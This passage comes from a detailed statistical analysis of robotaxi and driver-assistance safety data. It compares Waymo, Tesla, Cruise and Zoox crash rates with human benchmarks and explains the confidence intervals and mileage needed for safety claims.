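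Waymo's baseline is the better of the two for judging robotaxis in San Francisco because it covers the streets where they drive. The San Francisco baseline also has a large influence on Waymo's overall result, since the city accounts for 30% of the company's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that its benchmark predicts.

### How much the result depends on the baseline

The next table keeps Waymo's rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and changes only the human benchmark. The rows without location weighting are based on the assumption that this weighting still raises the benchmark by 29%, as it did in 2024.

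| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Without location weighting | 2.92 | 77% | about 610 |
| Without the underreporting adjustment | 2.56 | 74% | about 510 |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% | about 360 |
| The Institute's city rates, weighted by Waymo's miles (no Atlanta) | 1.42 | 53% | about 200 |

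The comparison in the last row is deliberately harsh on Waymo. It counts every alleged injury in Waymo's record but only those human injury crashes that the police recorded, and it uses the wider San Francisco area. Waymo still has about half as many injury crashes as people do, so the choice of baseline can't explain the whole difference. The number of crashes avoided is much more sensitive to the baseline, falling from 841 to about 200.

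The airbag comparison is the strongest of Waymo's headline results because it is less sensitive to these choices. Removing the location weighting would change the reduction only from 82% to about 79%. Waymo doesn't adjust this comparison for underreporting, but human drivers probably leave some airbag crashes unreported too, and correcting for that would make the reduction larger.

Waymo's results have also been stable as the fleet has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction was still 96% at 271.3 million miles, and almost four-fifths of those miles came after the paper's data ended. In an earlier release, at around 170 million miles,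 Waymo reported overall reductions of 82% for injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 92% for serious injuries.

### Results by city

| City | All police-reportable crashes (Institute) | Injury crashes (Institute) | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Airbag crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower | 84% lower |
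| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | No Waymo crashes | 84% lower | 90% lower |
| Atlanta | Not studied | Not studied | 87% lower | 92% lower |

The two overall injury results, 81% and 82%, agree more closely than the results for any single city. Some of that agreement is luck, because San Francisco looks better in Waymo's count while Phoenix and Los Angeles look better in the Institute's, and these differences offset each other in the totals.

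The Institute's 35% for San Francisco is probably too low, because its human baseline includes the suburbs and, according to Waymo's release notes, California police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. This fits the Institute's data, in which injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix. Part of that difference may come from Arizona's lower reporting threshold ($300 of damage instead of $1,000), which adds minor human crashes in Phoenix and makes Waymo look better there. If California's records are missing many minor human crashes, injury crashes are the fairer comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate.

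Austin's result provides almost no evidence about safety because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there by the end of 2024. It had two police-reportable crashes, compared with 1.93 expected at the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo 4% above the human rate instead of 3%, apparently because of rounding at different stages. With two crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, which is 84% below its own benchmark and 63% below IIHS's human rate for the city.

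### Results by type of crash

Waymo's advantage varies widely with the type of crash. These are its injury crashes up to June 2026 for some of the main types:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
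| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |

Waymo says it avoided 841 crashes, 389 of them at junctions. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and the Institute's data suggest this is because a controller has much less influence over the driver behind it than over its own following distance. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting others was 91% below the human rate, while their rate of being hit was 40% below it. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so that difference could be due to chance.

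Both studies show large reductions in single-vehicle crashes, with an 85% reduction in the Institute's count. Their results for cyclists seem to conflict, with the Institute's rate 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

Another weakness of the Institute's split by who hit whom is that the researchers based it on accounts the companies wrote. Jang compared a language model's reading of such accounts with the contact areas recorded elsewhere in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the contact area showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they also relied on one-sided accounts.

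### Drunk drivers and newer cars

One objection to both studies is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison with average driving as useful, but caution that doing better than the average driver doesn't make a system "safe".

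To match Waymo, a human driver would need an injury crash rate that is 18% of the average on the company's benchmark, or 47% on the harshest baseline above. Many careful drivers might manage the 47%. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they crash less than good ones.

Professional drivers would be another natural comparison. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI (2023), studied human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and argued that national crash data can't give a suitable rate for that kind of driving. According to Cruise, the study put their rate at 64.9 crashes per million miles, which is 27 times the Institute's police-reported rate for the San Francisco area. The study must count many contacts too light for a police report, because worse driving alone can't explain such a large gap.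 The same 64.9 figure was the benchmark that made Gigaflow's simulated drivers look about 120 times better than people. Waymo says that no public data on ride-hail drivers cover the range of outcomes it reports.

A different objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while the human average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. According to Waymo, this braking halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so fitting it to every human-driven car would prevent about an eighth of crashes. Lowering the injury benchmark by that much takes Waymo's reduction from 82% to 80%. The Swiss Re insurance study tested the objection more directly. When it compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's reductions fell by only two percentage points.

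### Empty cars

The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the Institute's 64 driverless crashes, or 48%, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo's airbag results show that empty cars can't account for most of its advantage, but they don't show how large the effect is.

The Institute's data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury crash rate. With people in the car, 15 of 33 crashes involved a known or possible injury. If the same share had applied to the empty cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes in total instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would be 65% below the human rate instead of 75%. Scaling up Waymo's own injury rate in the same proportion changes its reduction from 82% to about 75%.

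Jang also estimated the effect of empty seats, using 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of them, compared with 65.6% of the human crashes. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the share rose to 43.8%, making the gap about 42% smaller. These shares measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so they don't mean that empty seats account for 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route, time and speed.

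Putting fewer people at risk benefits the public, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but extra traffic could offset that benefit. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. If half the fleet's miles are empty, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human benchmark. This comparison is still somewhat unfair to Waymo, because human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

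If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before they caused more injury crashes than they prevented. Waymo understates its case when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%.

### Roads, hours and the company's own mileage

Neither study could fully match the conditions in which Waymo and people drive. In the Institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human figure is uncertain because almost a quarter of those records give no speed limit, but the missing records are too few to explain the gap. If Waymo drives mostly on slower streets, its crashes will tend to be milder whether software or a person is driving. Researchers can't correct for this because nobody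 has published human mileage by speed limit for these cities.

The comparison may be biased against Waymo because it doesn't account for time of day. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if the fleet does more of its driving then, the human benchmark should be higher than it is. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so the benchmark can't be adjusted for this either. No city in either study gets much snow, so the results don't cover driving in it.

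Both studies also exclude freeways, where 22% of the human crashes happened. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) describes the human benchmarks that Waymo's researchers have already prepared for one.

A more basic concern is that Waymo supplies both its own mileage and the crash reports. The Institute used the same mileage, so its study doesn't independently verify that figure. Researchers from both groups also helped write the RAVE checklist, so the two aren't fully separate. But Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to make an average injury crash rate look like an 82% reduction, and more than threefold to produce the Institute's 68%. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, the true reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

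Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry. Federal regulators took action against Cruise after it failed to report a pedestrian crash in full. Serious crashes are hard to hide because the people in the other car can report them too, so any gaps are more likely among minor crashes.

Jang's study avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. In rear-end crashes, human-driven cars hit others as often as others hit them, while automated cars hit others only 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. These results fit the pattern in Waymo's figures but can't confirm the overall reduction, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of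 every type would have the same mix.

The human mileage is probably less reliable than Waymo's, because Waymo can read its miles from its cars, while the official human figures are estimates. In the Institute's data, human mileage between 2023 and 2024 fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% in the San Francisco area, although the number of crashes changed by less than 5% in both places. As a result, the human crash rate appeared to jump in Phoenix and drop in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report, and found that it didn't affect their overall conclusions.

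## Comparing one automated system with another

Waymo and Tesla both publish rates for crashes that set off airbags, and either company can have the lower rate, depending on which airbags and roads are counted. Tesla counts only its own car's airbags, and most miles driven with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are on highways, while Waymo's figures exclude freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had 0.29 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in any vehicle, up to June 2026. Tesla's rate for FSD was 0.20 from January to October 2025, which looks about 30% lower. If only the Waymo car's airbags and only FSD's driving off the highway are counted, the rates are 0.05 for Waymo and 0.34 for FSD, and Waymo's looks 85% lower.

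The FSD rates come from the collision counts in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the company's request for European approval. The second comparison is fairer, but it still compares driverless taxis in a few cities with a Level 2 system that car owners supervise across North America.

### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it fires the Tesla's airbags or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner. A "minor" collision changes the car's velocity by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds without firing any of these. Tesla doesn't count gentler contacts, so its rule would exclude the 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with a Delta-V below 1 mph. It could also exclude a fatal collision with a pedestrian, because the impact barely slows the car.

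A collision counts against FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected in a letter to NHTSA that the federal reporting window is 30 seconds (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Thirty seconds is too long for a crash rate, but the choice of window affects FSD's rate more than the rate for the cars Tesla compares it with. The dossier lists 382 major collisions for FSD and 12,668 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. If a longer window moved 50 collisions from the manual group to FSD, FSD's rate would rise by 13% and the manual rate would fall by 0.4%. Tesla could show how much the window changes the comparison by publishing the counts for several windows.

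The senators also point out that Tesla relies on data the cars transmit, so its data may omit a crash that destroys the transmitter. That would affect the worst crashes most. Outsiders can't easily check for such gaps because Tesla redacts many details from its federal crash reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with three fatal crashes that became known in November.

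### Tesla's "US average"

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a product page, advertises seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD. The comparison is with an estimated US average, which Tesla calculates in three steps:

1. It takes the miles driven by all US vehicles and divides them by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.
2. It splits the result into highway and non-highway rates, using the proportions it finds among manually driven Teslas.
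3. It estimates the rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major ones among manually driven Teslas.

The first step counts different events for Teslas and for the US average. If a crash disables one car and the other drives away without its airbags deploying, both cars count towards the US average, but a Tesla in the second car's position would not be counted as having a major collision. Because of the third step, the US average for minor collisions uses no data on minor collisions outside Tesla's fleet. Tesla assumes that every other make has the same ratio of minor to major collisions as manually driven Teslas, about three to one.

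The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Koopman concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's claims are too flawed to support anything useful. That is fair for the sevenfold figure, but the later dossier is better evidence because it compares FSD with other Teslas and separates the types of road.

### How the mix of roads changes a total

Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that drives mostly on highways can have a low total without driving well. In this invented example, each system drives 10 million miles:

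| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 crash in 2 million miles (0.5 per million) | 6 crashes in 8 million miles (0.75 per million) |
| City | 16 crashes in 8 million miles (2.0 per million) | 5 crashes in 2 million miles (2.5 per million) |
| Total | 17 crashes (1.7 per million) | 11 crashes (1.1 per million) |

System B has 50% more crashes per mile than System A on highways and 25% more in cities, yet its overall crash rate is 35% lower. If both systems did half their driving on each type of road, A would have 1.25 crashes per million miles and B about 1.63.

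The same effect is present in Tesla's data, though it doesn't reverse the result. These are major collisions per million miles in North America:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD | Manual, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
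| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% lower |

If the manual drivers had driven on FSD's mix of roads, their rate would have been 0.39 instead of 0.51, and FSD's advantage would have been 49% instead of 61%.

The sevenfold claim breaks down roughly into three factors. The first, about 2.8, is the gap between Tesla's figure for the US average and manually driven Teslas, which has nothing to do with FSD. Road mix contributes about 1.3. The remaining factor of two reflects the software and the person supervising it, along with any differences in traffic, weather or time of day, which Tesla says it can't control for. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such limit.

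A change in the mix of roads can also hide progress. FSD's total rate of major collisions fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, while owners used it more in cities. With the 2024 mix of roads, the rate would have fallen by 26%.

### The supervisor is part of the result

A supervised system's crash rate depends on how often the software would crash if left alone, and how often the driver steps in successfully:

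$$\text{observed rate} = \text{unsupervised rate} \times (1 - \text{share the driver prevents})$$

Suppose one system would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, and its drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. A second would crash only twice in the same distance, but its drivers have come to trust it and prevent only 90%. Both have an observed rate of 0.2 crashes per million miles, even though the first would crash ten times as often without drivers.

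Tesla agrees that the driver affects FSD's collision rate, and argues that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent its safety. That is reasonable for a product that a driver always supervises, but it also means the rate can't show how safe a driverless Tesla would be.

Human supervision of driver-assistance systems often fails. NHTSA studied crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, that happened before a recall meant to keep drivers more attentive. In 59 of 109 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, more than ten seconds. Better driver monitoring could therefore lower a supervised system's crash rate even if the software drives the same way.

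Trained supervisors make it even harder to isolate the software's own performance. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a major or minor collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. But at FSD's North American rate of about 0.8 major and minor collisions combined per million miles, a fleet would have a better than even chance of having none over that distance.

### Tesla's robotaxis

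Tesla's robotaxi service gives more direct evidence about the company's Level 4 driving, but people also supervised the cars early on. *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor.

News outlets divided the crashes in Tesla's federal reports by different estimates of its mileage. TechSpot used about 500,000 miles up to November 2025, while Fortune (2026) put the paid mileage at 700,000 by then and about 800,000 by mid-January.

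| Period and mileage | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| To November 2025, TechSpot's mileage | 9 | 18 |
| To November 2025, Fortune's mileage | 9 | 13 |
| To mid-January 2026, Fortune's mileage | 14 | 18 |

The comparisons with people vary even more. TechSpot put the robotaxis' crash rate at nearly ten times the human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, while Electrek's headline was *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Much of the gap disappears if unreported human crashes are included, which TechSpot estimates would raise the human rate to one crash every 200,000 miles. Neither comparison is sound, because Tesla's reports can include contacts that nobody would report to the police or an insurer. Electrek's list includes an animal hit at 27 mph and a collision while reversing at 6 mph.

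Waymo's federal reports are a closer match. After removing non-crashes and events on private property, Teoh and colleagues counted 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate of 18 per million is more than twice as high, even though its cars had safety monitors and the reporting rule covered fewer crashes by then. But nobody has screened Tesla's 14 reports in the same way, and its mileage is just as uncertain. If Fortune's "paid miles" leave out empty driving, and half of Tesla's driving was empty, its rate falls to about 9 per million. Tesla's early robotaxis probably crashed more often than Waymo's, but these figures can't show by how much.

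Tesla later removed the monitors from some cars. In July 2026 its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal reports have no "notable" category. If the word means a crash that injures someone, we can learn little from the result, because a fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average only about 0.25 such crashes over that distance.

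The fleet changed again on 3 September 2026, when Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By mid-November Tesla had reported more than 40 robotaxi incidents, including eight Cybercab crashes (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). Four of the eight involved driverless Cybercabs, and the other four involved versions with manual controls and a human supervisor, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Dividing these incidents by the 380,000 miles would give the wrong rate, because many of the incidents happened with a monitor on board or after July.

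The severity of Tesla's reported incidents also varies widely. One was contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and another was hitting a pothole at 5 mph, which Teoh and colleagues would probably not count as a crash. A 5 mph crash in Austin sent someone to hospital, and the report of a 53 mph crash in Florida lists the injuries as unknown.

*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes two low-speed collisions in Austin that happened while a remote operator was driving. These collisions provide little evidence about how the learned controller steers, but passengers are still exposed to them, so they belong in the service's crash rate, with a separate count for the software alone. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because takeovers that end safely don't produce crash reports.

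### Cruise, Waymo and Zoox

Teoh and colleagues split their counts of police-reportable crashes by company:

| Company | Reported crashes, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable or maybe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |

The share of a fleet's crashes that are serious can rise simply because the fleet has fewer scrapes, even if its serious crashes are no more common. The difference in this share therefore does not show that Cruise's cars were twice as dangerous as Waymo's.

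These counts can't be converted into rates because Cruise published no comparable mileage. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. To match Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles, it would have needed to drive 32 million driverless miles before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after a crash with a pedestrian. Waymo had driven only about 10 million by the end of that year. Cruise's rate was therefore probably higher, but the size of the difference is unknown.

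Some of that difference could come from where and when the companies drove:

| Share of driverless, police-reportable crashes | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% |
| In 2023 | 93% | 25% |
| On roads with limits of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| Struck or striking side-on (T-bone) | 29% | 17% |
| While reversing | 12% | 2% |

The higher shares of side-on and reversing crashes may reflect Cruise's driving, the streets of San Francisco, or simply fewer crashes of other types.

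Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has almost the same share as Waymo, but the two shares come from different kinds of operation. In the federal data, all the crashes listed with no operator were Waymo's, and all those listed with only a remote operator or assistant were Cruise's. The Zoox crashes must therefore have involved a driver in the car, except for any where the operator was unknown. Waymo also uses remote assistance, so the "remote" label partly reflects how each company filled in the form. Zoox has no published mileage to match its crashes.

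### What would have to match

Before anyone could rank two systems by crash rate, the figures would need to agree on:

- **Who was driving:** the software alone, a supervisor in the car, or a remote operator.
- **The event:** the same severity threshold, the same rule about whose airbags count, and the same time window for a recent takeover.
- **The mileage:** actual distances for the same months and vehicles as the crashes, with empty miles treated alike.
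- **The conditions:** the same cities, road types and hours, or separate rates that analysts can weight equally.
- **The software:** versions from about the same time, with enough driving on each to separate a real difference from chance.

No public pair meets all of these conditions.

| Pair | What roughly matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| FSD and Waymo | Airbags in the company's own car, driving off the highway | Supervision, cities, speeds, other restraints in Tesla's count |
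| Tesla's robotaxis and Waymo in Austin | City, federal reporting rules | Months, safety monitors, remote drivers, Tesla's mileage |
| Cruise and Waymo | Federal reporting rules, some driving in San Francisco | Cruise's mileage, years |
| Zoox and Waymo | Federal reporting rules | Zoox's mileage, drivers in the cars |

Waymo's and Tesla's Austin fleets could become comparable soonest, because both companies run driverless taxis there and file the same reports. At Waymo's injury crash rate in the city, Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles would have produced 0.2 injury crashes, so even perfectly matched data covering those miles could not have shown which fleet was safer.

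## How many miles or test runs a claim needs

If a fleet's crash rate gives an average of 0.2 crashes over some distance, the fleet has an 82% chance of having none. At three times that rate, the chance is still 55%. A clean record over so short a distance is almost no evidence either way. These percentages come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events:

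$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!} \qquad \mu = \text{rate} \times \text{miles}$$

Here $k$ is the number of crashes and $\mu$ is the average number at that rate. Waymo had driven 8.624 million driverless miles in Atlanta by June 2026 and lists 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, which means it had none. At the benchmark rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance. The chance that they would also have none is $e^{-1.9}$, or about 15%.

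### From a count to an interval

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses, calculates both limits from the formula above. The upper limit is the average count at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the average at which the observed count or a higher one would have that same chance.

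Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles across its five areas. If the expected number of such crashes over that distance were 8.77, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were 0.62, the chance of three or more would be 2.5%. Dividing these two numbers by the mileage gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's true rate is probably between 85% and 99% lower than theirs.

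For a count of zero, the upper limit is 3.69. Three of Waymo's areas had no crashes with serious injury or death, but the evidence differs widely between them:

| Area | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest rate that fits, against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% | 94% higher |
| Austin | 3.6 | 2.8% | 3% higher |
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0.004% | 63% lower |

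The Los Angeles result is solid, Austin's is borderline, and Atlanta's is not established. Waymo's charts show the intervals, but quoting only the "100%" leaves them out.

These zeros may also change. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash's severity as unknown, so a serious crash from the latest months may enter the count later. Two later crashes could also end the zeros in Los Angeles and Atlanta. In July, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of an October crash in Atlanta. In that account, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo, and two people in the speeding car alleged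 serious injuries. If Waymo had one crash in Los Angeles where ten were expected, its rate would still be at least 45% below the human rate. One crash in Atlanta, where two or three were expected, would be unremarkable for human drivers.

### Comparing two uncertain rates

The calculations so far treat the human rate as known exactly. When both rates are uncertain, the usual method looks at how the crashes divide between the two groups. Suppose the fleet has $x$ crashes in $m$ miles and human drivers have $y$ crashes in $h$ miles. If the fleet's rate is $R$ times the human rate, each of the $x + y$ crashes belongs to the fleet with probability

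$$p = \frac{Rm}{Rm + h}$$

An exact binomial interval for $p$, known as Clopper-Pearson, then converts into an interval for $R$:

$$R = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{h}{m}$$

For example, Waymo's fleet had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, against a human rate of 1.649 per million miles. Suppose the human rate came from only 10 million miles, which would contain about 16 crashes. The fleet would then account for 34 of the 50 crashes, and the interval for $p$ would run from 0.533 to 0.805. Converting both ends to crash rates puts the fleet's rate between 42% and 84% below the human rate. With the 17.8 billion human miles Waymo actually used, the interval narrows to between 59% and 80%.

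Adding more human miles would barely change the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 34 fleet crashes. The strength of the evidence depends on how many crashes the fleet's own miles would produce at the human rate, and how far its record differs from that number. Waymo's share of the trillions of miles Americans drive, which critics often call too small, is irrelevant.

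### The rule of three

A fleet with no crashes of some kind can still set an upper limit on its rate. The limit is the average at which a zero would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\mu} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$$

The true rate is therefore probably below 3 divided by the miles driven. The limit is 3 here and 3.69 in the table above because this test is one-sided and puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The rule also works for test runs, so a controller with no collisions in 300 independent runs probably has a collision rate below 1% per run.

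Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. A fleet that merely halves the human rate will have some crashes, and it needs far more driving to show the difference. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. For a halving, 80% power takes enough miles for human drivers to have about 19 events:

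| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles for an 80% chance of showing a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 12 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 93 million |
| Death, national rate | 0.012 | 250 million | 1.6 billion |

The rates of the most serious crashes are the hardest to estimate because those crashes are rare. Waymo's injury crash rate, based on 182 crashes, is known to within about 15% either way. Only three of its crashes involved serious injury or death, so the upper bound on that rate is 14 times the lower bound. The reduction in serious crashes is still convincing because 3 is so far below the comparison figure of 58.

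*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, made this kind of calculation famous. At the death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 fatal events, since $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars on sale.

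Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June, according to its *From the road* (2026). At that pace, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would still take over 40 years.

### What Waymo's fatal crashes can show so far

News reports and federal filings describe at least two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars up to June 2026, and another in August. All three Waymo cars were empty.

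- **San Francisco, January 2025:** A speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo, and a person in another car died. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025:** A motorcycle ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, according to Waymo's filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist died. Another car was also involved, and its driver fled, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports.
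- **Dallas, August 2026:** A car hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, police told FOX 4 for *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the Waymo slowed before contact and that police blamed nobody.

At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would result in an average of 3.3 deaths. Two or fewer would occur 37% of the time, so the two deaths recorded to June are compatible with no improvement over the national rate. The 95% interval for the death rate runs from 93% below the national rate to more than twice that rate.

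The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven few miles or none. It also has the mismatch of units that Scanlon and colleagues criticize in Kalra and Paddock. The national figure counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. Since many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, a human rate counted the same way as the fleet's would be higher. If it were 1.8 per 100 million miles instead of 1.2, human drivers would average 4.9 fatal involvements over Waymo's distance, and would still have two or fewer 13% of the time.

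The rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles includes every death, whoever caused it. Waymo has arguably caused no deaths, since another road user apparently started each of these crashes. The rule of three would then put its rate of caused deaths below 1.1 per 100 million miles, but a fair comparison would need the rate at which a human driver causes deaths.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Counting the Dallas death, it would need about 650 million miles with no further deaths to show a rate below 1.20. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that mileage in spring 2028. A fleet with half the national death rate would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching it without another death.

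The company also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations cover crashes that human drivers had, and a learned controller could have fatal crashes of a different kind.

### Pooling miles from different software

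Every calculation above treats the fleet as one driver with a constant rate, although Waymo keeps changing the software. The company pools its releases because splitting the mileage would reduce statistical power, and it notes that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' emergency-braking systems. The total is also weighted towards recent driving, as 37% of the miles to June came in the six months after December 2025, when the fleet had covered 170.7 million miles.

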